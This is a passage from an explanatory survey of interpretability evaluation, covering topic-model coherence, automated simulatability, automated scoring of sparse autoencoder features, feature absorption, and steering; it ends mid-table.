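Before recruiting participants, researchers can often check whether they need a study by computing several proxies for every sufficiently accurate model and seeing whether the same model scores best on all of them. If it does, the choice between those proxies doesn't affect which model is selected, though all of them may still miss something that matters to readers. If the proxies disagree, as with the balanced tree and the chain, a study can compare just the few leading models instead of hundreds.

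The value of such a study depends on how often people will use the model. If the wrong tree adds three seconds per case, a clinic with 100 cases a year loses five minutes and shouldn't spend $1,500 on the study. A lender whose staff process a million applications loses more than 800 hours.

However, response time doesn't measure the harm from a bad decision. In the apartment experiments, people who could simulate the two-feature model well still accepted an absurd price. So a hospital that wants nurses to catch a model's mistakes should count how many they catch with each tree. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are likely to know the task better and have more patience. Their time is also expensive, which is another reason to narrow down the candidates first.

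## Automatic scores that stand in for human readers

Because people's time is expensive, some researchers have tried to replace human readers with an automatic score. They design the score to match the answers people would give, rather than to count the parts of a model. In recent work, a language model often does the reader's task. This is still functionally-grounded evaluation because no person takes part, even though the results look much like those of a user study.

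### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

Topic models were an early test case. A topic model sorts a collection of texts by subject without needing labels. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and gives each topic a probability for every word in the vocabulary, but users normally see only a topic's most probable words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) gives two examples from news articles. The topic that begins "farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture" is easy to name, but the one that begins "stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients" could be about almost anything.

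Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it has not seen. This doesn't measure whether the model's topics mean anything to a reader, so Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed a test called word intrusion in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people to find the one that didn't belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but if the topic's own words seem unrelated, they can only guess.

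A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each task. One topic from the New York Times contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so at most one worker found the real intruder and the model precision was at most 0.125.

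Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best. But its topics did worst in the intrusion test, where latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats topics as nearly independent, did best in most cases. Adding topics improved the likelihood of all three models but seemed to make the topics less useful to people.

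The correlated model did not consistently predict best. It came first in only three of the six comparisons by likelihood, but in five by how highly it ranked the words that actually appeared in a document. The intrusion test may also have been unfair to it, because, as Chang and colleagues note, the intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot even if the topic itself was clear. Still, a researcher who chose models by predictive fit would often have ended up with topics that people found harder to understand.

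### Coherence scores

The intrusion test needs new participants for every new model. Coherence scores replace them with word counts from a large reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, on the assumption that words about the same subject often occur close together. The version that did best overall in Lau and colleagues' comparison with human ratings uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b,

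NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the share of windows (short stretches of text) that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. NPMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, negative if less often, and 1 if they never occur apart. A topic's coherence is the sum of NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 windows, and "farm" occurs in 100 of them, "rice" in 100 and "food" in 400.

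| Pair | Windows with both words | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| farm, rice | 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| farm, food | 40 | 4 | 0.42 |
| rice, food | 20 | 4 | 0.26 |

The coherence of this three-word topic is 1.01. If "stories", "receive" and "clients" each occurred in 100 windows and each pair shared just one window, every NPMI would be 0 and so would the coherence.

To validate such scores, Lau and colleagues had online workers rate the topics from Chang and colleagues' study on a three-point scale. When the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics, each model's average rating and average NPMI score had a correlation of 0.98 for the newspaper topics and 0.90 for the Wikipedia topics. Without the denominator in the NPMI formula, the Wikipedia correlation was 0.49. The denominator caps each word pair's score at 1. Without it, a single pair of very rare words can dominate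 the total.

Each of these correlations comes from nine averages, so it hides disagreement about individual cases, as does Piltaver and colleagues' 0.97 for the number of leaves. Lau and colleagues also automated the intrusion test. For single topics, the automated results correlated with the human ones at about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of the human annotators. These automatic scores are therefore more reliable for comparing whole models than for deciding whether a particular topic makes sense.

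All nine models also came from the same three families. Researchers later used coherence to compare topic models built from neural networks, which scored higher than the classical ones. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, point out that nobody had validated the scores for neural models with human experiments. They compared a leading classical model with two neural ones on two datasets, using both ratings and word intrusion. The automatic scores favored one model in cases where there was no clear winner in the human evaluations.

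A proxy may lose its value this way because researchers have started selecting models by it. High coherence is fairly good evidence of clear topics when nobody chose the models for their coherence. Once researchers compete on the score, some high-scoring models will group words that co-occur without being any clearer to people, and a validation study on older models can't reveal this.

### A language model that predicts another model

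Automated simulatability gives the task of forward simulation, predicting a model's output, to a large language model called the simulator. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested a procedure of this kind, called ConSim, which some of them had helped to develop. In outline, it works like this:

1. Choose a model to explain, for example a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies.
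2. Generate explanations. These may list the words that mattered most, justify a prediction in plain language, or describe concepts in the classifier's internal activations.
3. Give the simulator a description of the task, some biographies with the classifier's predictions, and the explanations.
4. Ask the simulator to predict the classifier's output for new biographies, this time without explanations.
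5. Compute the share of predictions that match the classifier's, and compare it with the share when the simulator received no explanations at all.

The last step matters because the simulator may already be able to do the task. A language model can distinguish a dentist from a surgeon without any information about the classifier. To limit this advantage, the test cases contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions by the classifier, so a simulator that always gives the correct label will score 0.5 on average.

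Poché and colleagues gave simulators only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, and the simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator has to match the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the same texts often mislead both models.

Explanations improved the scores slightly with three of the four simulators, but not with Llama 3.1 8B, which was the weakest at matching the classifier. The content of the explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "faculty" and treated them as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712.

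The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. This fits Poché and colleagues' hypothesis that simulators mainly solve the task themselves and use the explanations to adjust their answers only slightly.

ConSim's remedy is to hide the class names. If the simulator is given only "Class 1" and "Class 2", it can't solve the task directly and has to work out what the labels mean. But an explanation can reveal their meaning. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless method that explains each prediction by naming the class, so that the explanation for a "Class 1" prediction is "surgeon". These explanations contain no information about how the classifier works, yet the method beat every other concept method once the class names were hidden.

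They recommend including a useless method like this in every such comparison, using several simulators, and testing on tasks that language models can't easily solve on their own. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. A more capable simulator could make better use of explanations, but it could also solve more tasks without them.

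People can take the same shortcut, and the teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey may have done so. A study of explanations therefore needs a control group that receives none, whether the participants are people or language models.

### How to score a description of a feature

Automated interpretability scores rate descriptions of single parts of a network, rather than explanations of its predictions. Researchers use them mainly for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few learned features. A feature might be active on words about farming and nearly inactive elsewhere.

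To find out what a feature responds to, a program runs the language model on a large amount of text and collects passages where the feature is active. Another language model, the explainer, turns these passages into a short description. A scorer, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages. The table shows three versions of this test.

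| Test | Question for the scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the feature on each token (word or part of a word)? | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Is the feature active anywhere in this passage? | Balanced accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Do the marked tokens fit the description? | Balanced accuracy |

In simulation, for example, if the real activations on the four words of "She planted rice today" are 0, 0, 5 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 2, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 8 instead of 5 is not in itself a mistake.

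Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive ones that it rejects. With 20 active and 5 inactive passages, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

### Good scores without the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked whether the layout of the test gives away the answers. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and scores. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth of 17 tokens in 91% of these passages. The marks almost always include the ninth token in active passages and almost never in inactive ones.

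A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the descriptions.

The score of 0.979 depends on where the marks were placed. Neuronpedia doesn't store them, so Chen had to rebuild them from the code and infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks in inactive passages were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. But inactive passages also have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active ones, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969 without relying on the inferred positions.

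Chen found a different clue in the order of the sequences in data that OpenAI published in 2023. Each neuron's file begins with the five sequences that activate it most. Predicting activity on only those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the neuron descriptions. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the sequences.

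The language models did not consistently follow the ninth-token rule, since they would have scored higher if they had. They were also mostly right on the passages where the rule gives the wrong answer, although Chen had only 16 such passages per scorer. The results therefore don't show that the models were cheating. Still, a score of 0.838 is not in itself evidence of a good description, because someone could score higher by following the rule without ever seeing the description.

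Chen also tested whether the layout affects which features look most interpretable. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers. For 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on web text cut at random points. The layout may explain only part of this drop, because the passages also differed in length and in how many were inactive. The features ranked fairly similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The test didn't show that the layout harmed the ranking, but with only one scorer and 49 features, it couldn't rule that out.

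### Shuffled and missing descriptions

One way to check whether a scorer uses the descriptions is to shuffle them, so that each feature is paired with another feature's description. On the randomly cut web text, shuffling reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and that of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, from 0.194 to 0.019, which shows that both had been using the descriptions. The best rule that predicted activity at one fixed position for all features scored 0.015 on the same text.

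Chen treats a score as evidence about a description only if it is higher than the best score a rule can get on the same passages without using the description, and only if shuffling lowers it to that level or below.

Blanking the descriptions given to a trained network can overstate how much they contribute to its score. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages and then blanked the descriptions, which cut its score to 12% of the original. The same kind of network trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the original score. The first network had never seen a blank description during training, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Shuffled descriptions avoid this problem because each one looks like a normal description.

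Researchers can also remove the clues from the test. Cutting passages at random points stops the position of the peak from revealing the answer. In fuzzing, the number and position of the marks should follow the same distribution in active and inactive passages. Chen proves that under this condition no rule based only on the marks can beat chance on average, but does not build such a test.

### When a more correct explanation doesn't help

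A description that passes these controls contains information about a feature, but a person may not be able to use that information. The same doubt applies to correctness (also called faithfulness), which measures how accurately an explanation reflects what a model relies on. Researchers routinely treat more correct explanations as better for users.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Participants saw jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. Class A curves had an added peak, and Class B curves had an added valley. The peak or valley covered 15% of the curve at a random position. Random ups and downs of similar size made it hard to find, so participants also saw a heatmap that highlighted part of the curve as important.

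The researchers divided participants into four groups. In one, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley exactly, apart from some noise. In the others, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right region. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was, and participants had no prior knowledge of the subject to rely on.

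| Overlap of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit both a drop of 15 points and no drop. Baer and colleagues found no significant difference between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of ten points or more.

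They interpret this as a threshold, below which making explanations worse does no further harm. The flat part of the pattern is weak evidence for that, because people with 70% overlap already scored close to chance, and a drop of ten points would have taken them well below it. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar in size (6.6 and 8.1 points), so the results also fit a steady decline that stops near chance.

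The evidence is clearer that a correct explanation is not enough. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, but many others stayed near chance. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys determined the class. When asked what pattern the AI used, some participants in each group described only the highlighted areas. These explanations would get a perfect correctness score regardless of how well each reader understood them.

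Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 could name the right pattern. The task was abstract, so the others may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. With 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted barely better than chance.

Baer and colleagues tested one kind of error in one kind of explanation. Every group received a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the less correct heatmaps were useless or misleading. But researchers often rank explanation methods by small differences in correctness, and this study gives them no reason to assume that users would notice such small differences.

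### What scale can justify

The best argument for automatic scores is that people can't score every feature by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that researchers usually inspect only around a hundred by hand. At five minutes per feature, one person would need almost 22,000 hours to inspect the largest of these autoencoders, or about twelve years of full-time work. A language model can score all the features, and rescore them after every change to the autoencoder.

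Scale matters less for comparing the average interpretability of two autoencoders, because people can judge a random sample of features from each. If 60 out of 100 features make sense to them, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. Automatic scores are more useful for searching all the features or looking up a particular one, but then the score has to be right about individual features. The automated intrusion test was noticeably less reliable for individual topics than for whole models.

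More recent results are better. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intrusion test to features, which removes the need for a written description. The scorer sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. The researchers did the test themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. In a smaller check, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other.

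This is the right kind of evidence, because people and language models did the same task on the same features. But the features came from a language model with only 135 million parameters, and the human judges had designed the test. The choice of scorer also matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with the human scores.

Agreement between language models can't replace comparison with people. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the larger language models mostly agreed with each other slightly more than with the human judges. This may be partly because the language models answered 100 questions per feature and the people only 10 to 20, which makes the human scores noisier. But language models may also share biases that people don't have, which can lead several of them to agree on a wrong answer.

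The DECODE system tries to use people's time where it matters most. It collects descriptions from three language models, rates them with three metrics, and recommends features for an expert to review. A classifier then learns from the expert's labels and applies them to similar features. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between descriptions as a sign of reliability, but add the metrics and human review because the language models may share biases. They tried the system with three experts on 16,384 features.

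A team that relies on automatic scores can run a similar check on a small scale. Checking 100 features at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. The team should choose some features at random and some for their high scores, because the highest scores are the most likely to be too high by luck. When the team switches to a new kind of model, it should repeat the check on that model's features. Coherence scores agreed well with people on the topic models that Lau and colleagues tested, but such agreement may not carry over to other kinds of model.

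## Activation sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Many of the features that language models now describe and score come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), for example, shows a neuron that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on tokens with capital letters or numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it helped a language model recognise people's gender or profession.

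A common explanation is superposition. On this view, a language model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the activation on a token is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of "Canada", where the concepts might include "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A model can store far more concepts than it has neurons if the directions are nearly at right angles and few concepts occur at once, but each neuron is then used to represent many concepts.

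A sparse autoencoder is meant to find directions in a model's activations that each match one concept. It has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so it could reconstruct the same activation in many ways, and sparsity is supposed to select the right one. If each feature matches one concept, the activation for "Canada" needs only a few features. If the features mix concepts, the autoencoder will usually need extra ones to cancel the unwanted parts. The reconstruction with the fewest active features should therefore have one concept per feature. This argument is plausible when concepts occur independently, but much weaker when they often occur together.

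### Training a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder first turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations h, and then uses h to compute a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many features can be exactly inactive. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the usual training loss:

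‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the same L1 penalty as in lasso regression, applied to activations instead of weights. The columns of W_D have a fixed length because otherwise training could shrink every number in h and enlarge the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making h sparser.

Researchers report this sparsity as L0, here the average number of active features per token. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and their L0 ranged from 3 to 215 depending on the part of the network. Some newer designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the K largest activations, which sets L0 directly. These methods do not make the language model itself sparse, since all of its weights can still be non-zero.

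A code can be sparse, as measured by a low L0, without having features that people can describe. A feature that people describe correctly may still play no part in how the network produces its output.

### Researchers rate features and neurons

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The raters saw the tokens and passages on which each unit was most active, and the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off. The raters also wrote a description of each unit.

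| Units | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on guessing professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Autoencoders have good early support. Even random features scored 20 points higher than random neurons, and the features that mattered for a task scored higher still.

The raters judged how understandable each unit seemed, but nobody checked whether they could predict its activity. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. The raters were also machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may be better than most people at reading such displays. The study compared features with neurons, not sparser autoencoders with less sparse ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from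 sparsity.

### A cheaper code that hides a concept

The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong decomposition even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a general concept is present on 10% of tokens, and a special case of it is present on 2%, all of them within that 10%. An autoencoder could have one feature for each concept, or it could build the general direction into the special feature and leave the general feature inactive on the special-case tokens.

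| Tokens | Separate coding | Absorbed coding |
|---|---|---|
| General concept only (8%) | General feature | General feature |
| Special case (2%) | General and special features | Special feature |
| Active features per token | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation equally well, but the absorbed one is sparser. It also has a lower L1 penalty, though by a smaller margin. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, separate coding has a penalty of 2 on a token with the special case. The absorbed code uses the diagonal between them, which reduces that penalty to √2, or about 1.41. The average penalty per token is then 0.108 instead of 0.12.

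Someone who looks at examples where the general feature is active will find that it is always right, but won't see that it misses a fifth of the tokens where the concept is present.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and first produced it with artificial data. An autoencoder trained on four independent concepts recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the rarer concept's feature absorbed the common concept's direction, as in the example above.

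They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, by having the model name the first letter of a word. One autoencoder had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The second feature was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

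Chanin and colleagues showed through an intervention that the model relied on this contribution. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders with a lower L0 or more features, so an autoencoder that scores better on sparsity can be worse at tracking a concept. Changing the size or sparsity did not remove the problem. They consider their estimates conservative because they counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly took over. However, the evidence from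 language models mostly concerns the first letters of words, and other concepts may be affected more or less.

Some ways of splitting a concept are harmless. One autoencoder had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a reader can easily find both and treat them as a pair. But a reader would not guess that a feature for words starting with S leaves out "short".

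### Allowing too few active features

A sparse autoencoder can merge two concepts into one feature even when the concepts don't form a hierarchy. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the second is present on 80% of the tokens that contain the first. If the autoencoder may use only one feature per token, a feature for the first concept alone leaves a squared error of 1 whenever both are present, or 0.8 on average over those tokens. A feature that points halfway between the two directions leaves no error when both are present and 0.5 when only the first is, for an average of 0.1, so training will favor the merged feature.

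Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed concepts, while with an L0 of 18, some features did but many were correct.

The researchers also built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to five active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the autoencoder that had learned mixtures. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and anyone who did that here would have rejected the correct one.

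Mixtures can also involve concepts that rarely occur together. Texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, so a feature for French poetry might include a negative component for Harry Potter. A person who reads the texts that activate it most strongly is unlikely to notice.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by looking at the angles between the learned directions. Features that contain parts of the same concepts tend to point in similar directions. On the artificial data, the directions were closest to perpendicular at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 they selected matched the L0 at which a few features best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

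This replaces one proxy with another, but the researchers could check the new one against known answers. They also found that if an autoencoder's L0 started too high, it still learned the right features when they lowered L0 during training. An autoencoder that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when they raised it, so it seems safer to start with too many active features than too few.

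### Features that miss similar text

A description usually summarises the passages that activate a feature, so it can be accurate for those passages but also apply to many that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of new passages that activated it. For example, a watermelon feature that is active on four of ten new passages about watermelons has a sensitivity of 0.4.

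One study examined an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable passages. To check, Tian and colleagues had people judge generated passages without telling them which had activated their feature. The judges considered 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Unsuitable passages are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

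Tian and colleagues found only 82 interpretable features with poor sensitivity out of 1,347 (6%), although they write that there are many. The true share may be higher, because they excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled. Some were too rarely active to test, and others did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider, even though wider ones usually reconstruct activations better.

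### Vision models with equally sparse codes

If a low L0 were enough to make features understandable, autoencoders with the same L0 should produce features that people understand about equally well. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) allows a check on this, although its aim was to compare vision models. The researchers trained an autoencoder for each of six models, with exactly 38 active features per image patch.

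The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. A click score of 50 corresponds to chance.

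| Model | Training | Click score | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The scores differ by up to 15 points even though L0 is the same. ViT-S is a smaller model, but the other five also had the same number of autoencoder features. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood.

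The scores were closely related to a different kind of sparsity, namely how much of the image a feature covers. Colin and colleagues measured this from the heatmaps:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, x lists their values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 1 if all the activity is on one pixel, 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four share it equally. Across the six models, average H had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with how well the written descriptions matched the images. L0 limits how many features are active on a patch, but a feature can still spread over much of the image, which makes it harder for people to point to or name.

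The study included only six models, which is very few for a correlation, and they differ in many other ways. It also tested only one value of L0 and did not include neurons for comparison. The results show that equally sparse codes can differ considerably in how well people understand them, but they don't show whether a lower or higher L0 would make codes easier to understand.

Colin and colleagues chose clicks partly because an older test was too easy to pass. In that test, people see examples of what does and doesn't activate a unit, then choose which of two new images activates it. When the researchers replaced the activating examples with nearly uninformative ones, people were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. In an earlier study, people had been right 83% of the time for the first model and 80% for the second, but the second result was further above its baseline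 (26 points versus 23).

### Features of the network or of the text

A feature that people can describe well may still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. One way to test this is to train autoencoders on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test and stated their conclusion in the title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

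A likely reason is that the text has structure before a network processes it. If every occurrence of "short" enters the network as the same random list of numbers, an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even if the network has learned nothing. A description of that feature would be correct and would pass Chen's shuffled-description test, which checks whether a scorer uses the description. A good score therefore can't show that features reflect something the network learned, though the result doesn't imply that features from trained networks are meaningless.

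If the features a sparse autoencoder learns are real parts of the network, separate training runs should find the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

Ghosh and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one and counted the pairs that pointed in nearly the same direction. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had such a match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction after 50 million tokens was already very close to that of the autoencoder trained on 500 million, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with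 less data. An autoencoder can therefore do well on reconstruction and automated interpretability while most of its features have no close counterpart in another run.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe a reply by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that separate runs reproduce. For example, two runs may find the same plane but represent it with different axes. This suggests the autoencoders are detecting something real. But people name the individual features, which correspond to the axes, so different runs could still lead them to different accounts of the network.

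### Changing features to see what they do

A more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's description suggests. In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Strengthening a feature for cake should make the model generate text about cake.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0. They compared each one's automated interpretability score with a steering score, for which a language model judged whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.30, so if we pick two autoencoders at random, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65% of the time.

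| Approximate L0 | τ between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Supporters of sparsity can point out that the relationship was strongest at the lowest L0, the only value where it was statistically significant. But each row covers only 15 autoencoders from three language models, so differences between the models may have influenced the results.

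Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. These features steered the model about 53% better than those chosen by the best earlier method of its kind, but among them the correlation between steering performance and interpretability was about zero. To steer a model, researchers should therefore choose features by their effect on the output.

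*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a reason for this gap. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, but a feature's activity doesn't determine how changing it would affect the behaviour. In one example, a model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that ranked first by this kind of evidence hardly changed the probability, while deleting the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact to illustrate the point.

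They also compared two ways to predict the effect of deleting a feature. One multiplies the change in the activations by the gradient of the model's output, and it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. The other regresses the output on the feature's activation and was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, perhaps partly because the regression uses only the last token and so predicts no change for features that are active only on earlier tokens.

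Descriptions based only on when a feature is active do not show what the feature does. To find that out, researchers need to compute gradients or change the feature and observe the output.

Steering can itself be unreliable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated work by Anthropic using publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic results, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also struggled to tell apart features with similar themes. A few striking demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that a feature will behave as its name suggests in other settings.

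### Removing gender from a classifier

Researchers who still find sparsity useful tend to treat these failures as problems to fix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend choosing a better L0 rather than switching to a different method. Chanin and colleagues suggest penalties that allow for hierarchies of concepts, and note that absorption might help researchers find which concepts are special cases of others.

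The strongest evidence for this view in *Sparse Feature Circuits* comes from a practical task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies, using data in which gender always predicted the profession. They identified the features that most affected its answers, and a person inspected these and removed the ones unrelated to profession. The person removed, for example, a feature that was active on words about women and made "husband" more likely, but kept one for words such as "nurse".

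The table gives the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. An accuracy of 50% for gender would mean that the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
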